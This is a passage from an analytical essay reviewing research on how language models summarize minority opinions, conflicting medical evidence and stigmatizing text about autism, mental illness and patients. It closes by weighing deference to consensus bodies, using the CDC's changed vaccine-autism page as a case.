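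Some of the gap may also be reasonable. A short summary of 1,000 opinions probably shouldn't mention the one about kombucha, since even a strictly proportional summary would give it only a thousandth of the space. The gap is more troubling for people who described themselves as a minority, because many of them held fairly common views. The prompt may have contributed, since the model was asked for "an overall summary of the comments" with no mention of minority views.

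### Attempts to protect minority views

An obvious remedy is to have the model estimate how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. *REFER* (2025) uses four separate prompts to estimate these frequencies, write the summary, check it against the estimates, and correct it. According to Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, frequency-based prompting can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but is less reliable in smaller ones, which may fail to count the opinions correctly. This kind of prompting also applies the proportional standard, so it would preserve the essay's one sentence but not add another.

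Aghaebe and colleagues use a formula to combine opinions instead of leaving this to the model that writes the summary. They worked with film reviews, and for about 40% of the films, critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect. A model first records whether each critic liked the plot, the script, the performances and so on. The formula then finds the set of verdicts that conflicts least with all the critics taken together, and a language model turns these verdicts into prose. This method gave consistently good results across models, though some strong models, including GPT-5, did well without it.

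The method suits film reviews better than texts about autism. If the formula adds up the disagreements, the best compromise on each aspect is whatever most critics thought, so a lone dissenter's view could still be left out. Someone also has to choose the aspects in advance, and a list such as "symptoms, causes, treatment, family life" would leave out the essay's claim that the misunderstanding is mutual.

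Another approach is to give the model only a small sample that keeps the original distribution of opinions. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), summaries made this way overemphasized the majority less than standard summaries did.

Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that a model asked to supply perspectives missing from its input would often fail to do so. They asked models to comment on proposed regulations and compared the output with comments people had submitted. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments, and it lacked the arguments from lived experience that people made. Most models agreed most with government bodies and least with labour unions, and telling them to adopt a persona didn't fix the skew. The study tested how models write comments, however, not how they summarize them.

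Checking whether any remedy has worked is also hard. *When Models Disagree* (2026) examines 1,260 comments on what food shops must stock to take part in a US benefits programme. It argues that standard accuracy scores can make an analysis look valid even when nobody has checked whether it represents what the public submitted.

### Conflicting medical studies

Two people can both be right about their own experience, but if one clinical trial finds that a drug works and another finds that it doesn't, a summary has to weigh them. Counting the trials on each side is a poor way to do this, because one large, careful trial can be stronger evidence than several weak ones. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes reviews in which experts weigh the trials, so researchers can compare a model's conclusion with the experts' conclusion.

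DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether summaries respond to the mix of evidence. For films, they removed positive reviews in steps of 10% until none remained, and did the same with negative ones. The tone of the summaries generally changed less than the mix of reviews. The correlation between GPT-4's summaries and the critics' overall verdict fell from 0.90 with all the reviews to 0.68 when the researchers altered the mix. One possible explanation they mention is that models had memorized the original summaries. Results on Cochrane reviews also became less reliable when the researchers removed trials so that the correct conclusion changed. Reordering the inputs could also change a summary's conclusion, although GPT-4 was less sensitive to this than most models.

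Later models still had trouble when experts disagreed with the individual studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions and gave 24 models the underlying studies. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62% right. Its accuracy was 92% when every study pointed to the experts' answer and 41% when none did. Experts might disagree with every study if, for example, several weak trials all reported a benefit but the experts still considered the effect uncertain. Prompting the models to consider study design and the strength of the evidence didn't remove the pattern.

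Some of the drop may reflect poor reading rather than a tendency to count studies instead of weighing them. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study supported the experts' answer. If it misread a study, it could count that study as disagreeing, and the same misreading would probably make the combined answer wrong.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all the models wrote conclusions that matched the reversed claims, and their scores dropped to about 1. Ha and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness. It would be a weakness in a medical adviser, but a summarizer that receives only reversed abstracts is arguably right to report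 their claims.

The newest results concern single steps in weighing evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results from biology and asked how likely a related hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were not significantly better than answering 50% every time, by a standard score for forecasts. The models tested also tended to change their estimates too much after each result, and the order of the results affected their estimates. Further training on such problems made an open model much better calibrated. It's unclear what the overreaction implies for minority views, since it is almost the opposite of ignoring a dissenting result.

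Models can also recognize a relevant fact about the evidence but fail to use it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* with pairs of medical papers, some of which reported the same trial. In one case, GPT-5.5 was given a paper on a migraine drug, a later analysis of the same patients, and a separate trial. When asked which of the two additions was independent of the first paper, it chose correctly in all ten attempts. When asked separately to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent support in all five attempts. The same happened with the other two drug treatments in the original test. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) describes a similar gap between the information inside a model and the evidence grades it states.

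This error is subtler than the repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues found with identical tables, because the two papers contain different information. It may also be easier to fix. When Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence trial by trial, the model went from making the error in four of five attempts to making it in none, in both cases they tried. Results for smaller models were mixed.

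The three clinical texts on autism could have the same problem. If all three clinicians took their description of "deficits" from the same diagnostic manual, their agreement on that word is not three independent findings, and even the three sentences the proportional standard gives it may be too many. Each clinician's observations of particular patients would still be separate evidence.

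## Stigma that models add and stigma they pass on

Suppose a patient with liver disease has missed some doses of his medicine. One doctor calls him "noncompliant" in a hospital note, while another writes that he had trouble getting to the pharmacy. A model that summarizes the first note as "noncompliant with medication" passes on the doctor's wording, but if it summarizes the second note the same way, it adds the judgment itself. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell which happened.

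Fixing stigma that a model adds takes a better model, or at least better instructions. When the stigma comes from the source, the model can reword it, attribute it to the writer or leave it out, and the best choice depends on the text. A summary of a hostile newspaper column should convey the hostility, but few people who ask for a summary of a hospital note want it to include the doctor's annoyance.

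A model learns its default picture of a group from its training text, so the stigma it adds to a summary also comes from text. "Added" here means only that the stigma was not in the text the user supplied.

In principle, the stigma a model adds is easy to separate from the stigma it passes on. A researcher writes two versions of a text with the same facts, one neutral and one stigmatizing, and has a model summarize both. If stigmatizing wording appears in 10% of the summaries of the neutral version and 60% of the summaries of the stigmatizing version, the model accounts for 10 percentage points and the source for the other 50.

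None of the studies below tested summaries in this way. Researchers asked models to play characters, rate statements, rewrite posts, answer survey questions or choose treatments, and in one case asked people to read a model's answers. Applying any of these results to summaries is an inference, and it is safer for the results on rewriting than for those on survey questions.

### Default pictures of autism

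In Park and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o-mini tended to describe an autistic student as struggling and the other three students as responsible for making allowances. It is fairly clear that the label caused this, because each of the four characters took a turn as the autistic one and the researchers changed little else between versions.

After each conversation, the model answered questions as both characters. When the question didn't mention autism, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with their partner in 58% of conversations with the autistic character, compared with 43% of conversations with one another. When asked whether they had difficulties *because of* their partner's autism, they said yes only 35% of the time. The two answers are compatible, since some difficulties could have had other causes. But the model may also have reported fewer difficulties because the question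 mentioned autism. If so, asking a model directly about its prejudices would be a poor way to find them.

The autistic characters reported difficulties caused by their partner not being autistic 76% of the time. They still rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10, and some took off a fraction of a point because nobody had acknowledged their autism enough. In one explanation, the model suggested that a messy table with papers and coffee cups might overwhelm the autistic student, but it never raised such a worry about the others.

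No single answer here is necessarily wrong, since many autistic people do find some environments overwhelming and want accommodations. The bias appears across conversations. Non-autistic characters said they had treated their autistic partner differently in 77% of conversations, while autistic characters said this about their non-autistic partner in 39%. The model mostly had one side do the adapting, which leaves little room for the double empathy view that both sides misread each other. A summary with the same default might report that an autistic employee "succeeded with support from colleagues" when the source said only that the team did well.

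What a model classifies as offensive also matters, because a developer might ask it to remove stigma from a draft summary. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four small open models label 2,121 sentences as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) or not. They also compared the models with human raters, whom they had grouped by attitudes to autism and scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits. The models imitated raters who were biased against autistic people better than they imitated accepting or autistic raters.

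The models relied heavily on keywords. They often labelled "aspie" and "autie" as ableist even when autistic writers were describing themselves. They did not flag sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", even after being given 58 examples of such sentences that human raters had marked as ableist. One writer reasoned that being low on the scale made them "basically normal". The human raters objected to the implication that more autistic people are abnormal, but one model interpreted the sentence as "normalizing" autism, apparently in a good sense.

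Whether "deficit" is ableist is part of the dispute about autism, and a doctor who uses the word in a diagnosis may intend no insult. The result is therefore better evidence of whose judgments the models resemble than of how often they are wrong. Still, if one of these models cleaned up a summary of an autistic adult's essay, it might delete the word the writer uses for themselves and keep the diagnostic manual's vocabulary. All four models are small, so the ones most people use may behave differently.

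Rewriting text is closer to summarizing it than rating it is. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), ten small and medium-sized models rewrote about 2,120 Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. If a model stereotypes autistic speech, it should distort the autistic version more, whereas any general effect of rewriting should appear equally in both.

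The researchers dropped three models whose output was unusable. For the other seven, the autistic versions shared slightly less wording with the originals (0.019 less on a scale from 0 to 1) and were just as close in meaning. Both versions were noticeably more positive than the originals (by about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1).

The positive shift resembles the drift towards neutral tone in summaries of product reviews, but some of it is probably an artefact, because many of the outputs weren't rewrites. One model often produced a heading with nothing under it for the autistic version, and two others described the task instead of doing it. An empty heading is neutral, so replacing an angry sentence with one counts as a positive shift. The researchers also suspect that an instruction to save the results as a spreadsheet caused some of the stray text. They blame safety training for the failures,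 but the models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. The results are weak evidence that models have a stereotype of autistic speech, and they better support the conclusion that small models are bad at the task.

A small comparison in the same paper is more relevant to summaries. Two autistic adults and the models each explained their judgments of 15 disputed sentences. One writer had shared a funny story about their mother's continued denial of their autism, and a model flagged it as ableist for treating autism as a problem. Another writer asked whether "autism speak", meaning the American charity Autism Speaks, used to be good, and a model misread this as a question about how autistic people talk. Fifteen sentences are too few to show how often models make such mistakes, but a summary based on either misreading would attribute to the writer an opinion they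 don't hold, without any loaded word to alert the reader.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that models got 44.8% of statements about autism wrong, compared with 36.2% for people. The study compared 178 people in Spain with May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using 28 statements such as "Autistic people have no empathy". But its item-by-item results imply that people were wrong about roughly 22% of the myths and 28% of the facts, or 24% overall, rather than the reported 36.2%.

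The published 36.2% is much closer to the roughly 37% rate at which people agreed with the statements, true and false together. If the researchers averaged agreement instead of errors, a person who answered everything correctly would score 36%, because 10 of the 28 statements are true. The paper's item tables cover only the human answers, so the models' figure can't be recalculated the same way. It would be a mistake to cite this study as showing that models accept more autism myths than people do.

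### Mental illness and ordinary troubles

The evidence on mental illness comes mainly from a survey that researchers have long used to measure stigma among Americans. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, gave its questions to five models. Each model read a short description of a fictional person, with symptoms but no diagnosis. It then answered questions such as whether it would work closely with the person, live next door to them or let them marry into the family, and whether they were likely to be violent. The study counted both unwillingness and an expectation of violence as stigma.

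GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, did so 75% of the time. For alcohol dependence, the rates were 43% and 79%. Every model always rejected having the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. All but one consistently rejected working closely with someone who had schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and Llama 3.1 405B almost always rated the person with schizophrenia as likely to be violent. Depression generally attracted less stigma. None of the models gave a stigmatizing answer about the control case, a person who worries a little and sometimes sleeps badly.

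The models gave these answers despite instructions based on clinical guidelines, which included not stigmatizing the client. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70B version.

These answers are hard to interpret. A language model has no family, so it can only imitate a person's answer to a question about marriage, and Moore and colleagues point out that survey responses may not predict other behaviour. Writing a summary doesn't normally require the model to accept or reject the person described. All five models are also old. The refusals still tell us something about the models' associations, because the answer about marriage never changed even though the descriptions varied in race, gender and education.

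In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) at BetterHelp, an online therapy company, looked at how models reach these answers. They tested eight mostly newer models, added four conditions, and told the models to reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 then tagged stigmatizing statements in the reasoning, using categories that clinical psychologists had developed. On 100 examples that people had also annotated, 95% of its tags were correct, and it applied 92% of the tags it should have.

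The models' reasoning contained more stigma than their final answers. One model would let a woman with depression marry into the family because her condition "is treatable", which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to refuse. Another wrote that working closely with a man who heard voices "would be unsafe". The description presented him as withdrawn and mentioned no violence, so the model clearly added the stigma. If a model summarized the same description as "a potentially dangerous man with psychosis", readers would assume that the source had described him as potentially dangerous.

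Asking a model to play a therapist tended to make its final answers less stigmatizing but its reasoning more stigmatizing. The more capable Claude models also did better on final answers but not in their reasoning. Testing only the final answers would have made both look like improvements. Summaries are free text like the reasoning, but users see them as they see the answers, so it's unclear which they would resemble.

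The results changed most for the control case, a person with ordinary troubles. Moore and colleagues had found no stigma toward this person, but the models' reasoning contained plenty. Each model answered 42 questions about the person. Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags and the other models in the main comparison received 40 to 58, so most models averaged about one per answer. Usually the model had treated normal behaviour as a symptom. In one case, a model described the person as "a plausible candidate for a friendship" because their emotional struggles were "manageable". Removing the therapist role reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A model with this tendency could turn somebody's account of a bad month into a list of symptoms.

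Claude Opus 4.5's count may be low partly because the same model did the tagging and may have been lenient with reasoning like its own. Some of the other counts are questionable too. Eating disorders were among the conditions with the most tags, but one tagged statement only says that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder", which is what the researchers had written his description to portray. They objected that the model ignored the fashion for "clean eating" around him. That is a fair criticism of the model's reasoning but a weak example of stigma.

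The tags also include mild cases, starting at 2 on a five-point scale. When the researchers counted only moderate or worse cases, the reasoning still contained more stigma than the answers for most models, but not for the Llama models. None of the models' reasoning expressed two of the best-known human prejudices, that people never recover from mental illness and that it is a sign of weak character. Their defaults therefore don't fully match public opinion. When they associated a condition with danger, it was mostly schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, as with the public.

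### Stigma in clinical notes

The clinical texts in the invented set of ten contain no moral judgment. Real clinical notes often do. In Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, experts on medical stigma wrote a neutral note about a patient with each of four conditions, then made up to 21 changes to its wording. The changes were of three types:

| Type | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording |
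|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids in the emergency department |

The four conditions attract different kinds of stigma. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, and doctors may suspect patients who have it of seeking drugs. They may blame patients with obesity or cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) for their own illness. Patients with fibromyalgia have widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm, so doctors may not believe them.

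Nine models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the notes and chose one of four treatment plans. The most limited plan scored 0, the two intermediate plans 50 each, and the most comprehensive 100. For the man with cirrhosis, the most limited plan was to remind him to take his medicine, and the most comprehensive was to treat his swelling in hospital and refer him for a possible liver transplant.

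All nine models chose less treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. Altering one sentence shifted their decisions by a statistically significant amount, and altering more shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because there are no test results to weigh against the doctor's tone, and weakest for sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions most and GLM-5 least. The wording of the note affected decisions far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race, so a test that varied only those details would have missed most of the effect.

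The models also filled in a questionnaire that asks clinicians how much they like and respect a patient and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate or manipulate. Scores fell for every model and every condition, and blame lowered them the most. Gemini 3 Flash had the sharpest drop and Claude the smallest. A model could therefore recommend much the same treatment while giving a worse account of the person. That account is arguably the more relevant result for a summary.

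The stigmatizing and neutral notes report the same test results, but they are not quite identical otherwise, although Huang and colleagues say they match in every objective respect. "Frequently overuses" and "sometimes requires more" describe different amounts of drug use, which a careful doctor might consider when choosing an opioid dose. The neutral fibromyalgia note calls the patient "understandably frustrated", which is sympathetic rather than neutral. Part of the shift could therefore be a reasonable response to different information. More treatment also isn't always better, and the top score for knee pain went to both ordering a scan and referring the patient to a surgeon.

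Even so, small factual differences seem unlikely to explain why all nine models shifted in the same direction. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which doctors and trainees who read stigmatizing notes also chose less aggressive treatment. A summary that keeps "claims" and "insists" could affect the next reader's decision, whether that reader is a person or another model.

### Removing the wording

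Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having a model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment, which is the closest they came to testing summaries. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep every clinically important fact. They tried this with the most affected model for each condition. Rewriting the note helped less than letting the model reason for longer, which reduced the bias without removing it. Neither remedy improved the questionnaire scores much.

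Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble identifying stigmatizing language even though it influences them. This is plausible, and an ordinary request for a summary would give the model much less help than their prompt did. But a rewrite could also fail even if the model removed all the stigmatizing language. If the original says that a patient missed an appointment and ran out of oxycodone early, a faithful rewrite has to say so too, and those facts may be what affected the decision, so treatment choices alone can't show how much of the stigmatizing language survived.

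Summaries may also add stigma to neutral notes, because neutral wording is often longer. It gives a number or a reason where the stigmatizing version has a label. "Narcotic dependent" takes two words, while the neutral equivalent takes most of a sentence. A model that has to reduce a page to three lines may well write "noncompliant" and leave out the trip to the pharmacy. Someone could test this by having models summarize both versions of each paired note in the paper's appendix, then counting the expressions of doubt, blame and maligning and checking whether the summaries keep the reasons for missed care.

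A summary may need to keep some of this language, since a doctor's doubt can be informative. In the stigmatizing cirrhosis note, the patient "claims" to have been sober for 18 months, but the doctor gives no reason to disbelieve him, so the summary could write "reports" without losing information. If a blood test had contradicted him, the summary should mention the test, which would tell the next doctor more than "claims" does and let them judge for themselves.

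### When a model's answers reduce stigma

Models can also reduce stigma. In *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to opioid addiction. They randomly assigned participants to read GPT-4's answers to questions from Reddit, the top-voted Reddit comments or nothing. Participants didn't know whether a person or a model had written what they read. In one experiment, 2,141 people took part once, and in the other, 107 people took part daily for 14 days.

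The table shows the average change in attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5. Positive numbers mean less stigma.

| Attitude towards | Experiment | GPT-4 answers | Reddit comments | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication for addiction | Once | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| | 14 days | +0.44 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| People with the addiction | Once | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| | 14 days | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
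| The addiction itself | Once | −0.23 | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| | 14 days | +0.19 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

The result for medication, such as methadone, is the most convincing. GPT-4's answers did better than both alternatives in both experiments. The benefit over reading nothing was small after one session (0.14 points). It was larger after two weeks (0.34 points), though with fewer than 40 people in each group.

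After a single session, attitudes to the addiction itself were slightly worse in the group that read GPT-4's answers than in the group that read nothing. Reading about a treatment apparently does little to improve attitudes to the people who need it. Those attitudes didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and over 14 days they got worse in all three groups in the study.

Mittal and colleagues also report that GPT-4's answers helped people who started with negative attitudes but harmed those who started with very positive ones. This could be a statistical illusion, because people with extreme scores on a first survey tend to score closer to the average on a second one, even if nothing happened in between. A comparison with similar people who read nothing would help show whether the answers caused the changes.

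GPT-4's answers were more optimistic and supportive than the top-voted Reddit comments, and participants found them more credible. The comments were easy to improve on, and a leaflet by an addiction specialist might have done as well as GPT-4. They were still a realistic comparison, because someone who asks Reddit will probably read them.

The survey also counted as stigma the opinion that medication just replaces one drug with another, which is common in online discussions of addiction. Part of the measured improvement therefore came from people moving towards the medical view of a treatment. Defaulting to medical language can reduce stigma on one topic and add it on another. Many autistic people find medical framing stigmatizing, but for methadone it is less stigmatizing than the popular view.

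GPT-4 wrote its answers from scratch. If someone had asked it to summarize the Reddit threads, it would have worked from the comments that made attitudes worse. A faithful summary would have passed on some of that stigma, but one as encouraging as GPT-4's own answers would have misrepresented what people on Reddit said.

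## The case for following consensus bodies, and its limits

GPT-4's answers about methadone followed the medical view, which was also the less stigmatizing view on that subject. A developer might conclude that summaries should follow the medical view whenever there is one. In practice, this would mean following consensus bodies, which are organizations that issue collective expert judgments, such as guideline institutes, medical academies and public health agencies.

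The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most readers can't weigh the evidence on a technical question themselves.
2. Consensus bodies pool the knowledge of many experts, under a procedure that outsiders can inspect.
3. When experts agree independently of one another, their agreement is evidence that they are right.
4. A model that serves millions of people should not put its own judgment ahead of theirs.
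5. So a summary should adopt the consensus body's account.

Polling supports the claim about readers. KFF, an American health policy research organization, asked adults about the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. According to *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty*, 63% had heard it. Fewer than 5% called it definitely true, but most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Expecting much more of them would be unreasonable, since reading the studies properly takes training and weeks of work.

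A guideline panel has the training and time to evaluate the evidence. A good panel also publishes how it searched for and graded studies, along with its members' financial interests, so critics can find where it went wrong. AI models rarely provide a comparable record with their answers.

An eccentric medical theory could mislead people all over the world if Google's AI Overviews adopted it, whereas a doctor who held it would mislead only her own patients. One in three American adults has asked a chatbot for health advice, according to a 2026 KFF poll. Models aren't yet good enough at weighing evidence to offset this risk. In Polzak and colleagues' test, even the best model usually got the wrong answer when the experts had reached a conclusion that none of the individual studies supported.

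The argument for following consensus bodies is good for most medical questions. It is weaker when the bodies disagree, when they didn't reach their agreement independently, or when their account includes more than facts.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree. The novice can't check most of their claims directly, but Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence:

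- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- how people who assess expertise rate them, which includes their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Each way of judging an expert has weaknesses. An expert who answers every objection smoothly may just be a better debater. A track record is more useful, because some predictions are hard to understand when an expert makes them but easy to check later. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

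Goldman is wary of judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong, even if the second isn't fully independent.

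Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, so the odds that any given claim is correct are 4 to 1. A reviewer endorses 90% of the expert's correct claims and 30% of the wrong ones. The reviewer is three times as likely to endorse a claim if it is correct, so an endorsement raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. An endorsement from a follower who endorses everything leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

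### What independence is worth

Suppose five bodies each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

So the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five copy one another, they are all right together or all wrong together, and the figure stays at 80%. Most of the benefit disappears well before that point:

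| Bodies that share a single judgment | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three | 80% |
| All five | 80% |

Three bodies that copy one another are already a majority, so the two independent ones can never outvote them.

Readers usually see how the bodies voted, which changes the calculation. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the bodies are independent, five that all agree have about a 99.9% chance of being right. If three say yes and two say no, the majority has only an 80% chance, the same as one body alone. If the three copied one another and the two dissenters didn't, the vote is one judgment against two, and the majority has only a 20% chance of being right.

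This argument assumes that each body is right more than half the time. If a shared prejudice makes each one right only 40% of the time, adding more bodies makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

Real consensus bodies are only partly independent of one another. Two medical academies may read the same studies, so a flaw in those studies could mislead both, but each can still catch the other's misreading. The independence of the studies therefore matters at least as much as the number of academies. A model may also judge independence poorly from the texts alone, since the models Schuster and colleagues tested responded far more to repeated text than to additional sources.

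Boaz Miller, also a philosopher, argues in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Other possible explanations include luck, shared interests, and experts using the same words to mean different things. He gives three conditions that help rule these out: the experts share standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing; several different lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion; and the experts are socially diverse, so a prejudice common to one group is less likely to explain their agreement.

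### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, the CDC agreed with other medical bodies that vaccines don't cause autism. A saved copy of its earlier page begins by stating that studies have shown no link. The new version, which The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* dates to 19 November 2025, called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". Several CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees in the health department had made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, heads the department.

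The CDC's rewritten *Autism and Vaccines* emphasizes what studies haven't ruled out. No new evidence of a link prompted the rewrite. The page's timeline lists four official reviews, published between 1991 and 2021, that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and whooping cough vaccines, and the CDC had all four long before it rewrote the page. On the MMR vaccine, the CDC acknowledges that official reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but objects that the studies were only observational. It also mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines, then highlights a result from the supplementary tables that points the other way, although a few alarming results are expected by chance when researchers compare enough subgroups.

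The page is right that the evidence against a link to autism is much stronger for MMR than for some other vaccines considered individually, and a careful summary could mention this. But no study can show that a risk is exactly zero, so "studies have not ruled it out" would apply to almost any suspected cause of autism.

Other bodies kept the earlier position. According to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, researchers in seven countries have conducted 40 high-quality studies of whether vaccines cause autism since 1998, covering 5.6 million people. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called the conclusion that they do not "clear and unambiguous". According to the academy's page, one reason the idea persists is that doctors often first identify autism between 12 and 24 months, around the age of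 several vaccinations. The World Health Organization also found no causal link in the most rigorous research published through 2025.

The page has hardly changed since. It kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with a footnote saying the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. KFF Health News reports that Cassidy, a physician, had cast the tie-breaking committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation after securing promises about vaccine policy. In July 2026, the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), the CDC changed nothing else. Cassidy described the edit as a sign of good faith and agreed to support the nominee to lead the agency, but he and the head of a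 coalition of more than 300 autism scientists still call the page wrong.

NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the edited page still cited a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine two months after the publisher retracted it. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

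### Following agreement instead of a website

A model that always followed the CDC would have changed its answer overnight for no scientific reason. This is a serious objection to following a single website, but a weaker one to the argument for deference, which rests on pooled expertise and a public procedure. If the officials who spoke to CBS are right, the November change involved neither. The CDC earned its reputation through the work of its scientists, and that reputation doesn't automatically extend to everything on its website.

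Most of Goldman's kinds of evidence count against the page, and a reader can use them without reading any vaccine studies. Other experts overwhelmingly disagree with the page. Its argument relies more on missing studies than on positive findings. Political interests were openly involved in the July edit. The agency has a good track record, but it built most of that record when its position was the opposite of the page's.

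A better rule is to follow positions that several bodies share, check them against the evidence those bodies cite, and date the claim. A summary might then read, "Large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism, and the WHO and the American Academy of Pediatrics hold that there is none. Since November 2025, the CDC has said on its website that studies haven't ruled out a link." This reports the disagreement without presenting it as an even split among scientists.

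The date matters because a model's training data ages. A model trained before the change might write, "According to the CDC, vaccines do not cause autism." The claim about vaccines is still correct, but the CDC no longer supports it, and a reader who clicked on the link would find a page that contradicts the summary. That reader might then trust the whole summary less, including the correct claim about vaccines.

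Counting the official bodies that take a position can overstate its independent support. By early March 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had announced that they would no longer fully follow the CDC's new childhood vaccine schedule, according to KFF, but these aren't 30 independent judgments. If many of the states adopted the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule, they add little to the academy's own view. The 40 studies are better evidence, since researchers in different countries are less likely to share a mistake.

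Checking the cited evidence is also harder for models than it sounds. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics. For example, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customers reported a margin of uncertainty more than 50 times too narrow. The models nearly always found this flaw when asked to review the claim on its own. But in the threads, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

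The researchers then told the models to check the numbers, and concluded that this produced general suspicion instead of better judgment. That conclusion seems too harsh for two of the models. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the suspect one), a checklist lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. A simpler instruction to verify the figures lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.24 and 0.05, respectively. Prompting may therefore help some models, though the checklist named the exact errors to look for, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

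The CDC's page would be a hard test of this kind because it cites official reviews with page numbers, and a model that judges evidence partly by its appearance could easily give it too much credit. Checking whether other bodies agree is a useful safeguard because a model can do it without redoing the statistics.

### Whether chatbots repeat the page

No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots or AI Overviews repeat the CDC's new wording. The reasons to expect them to repeat it are indirect. The page ranks as an official source, and models tend to favor government sources when facts conflict.

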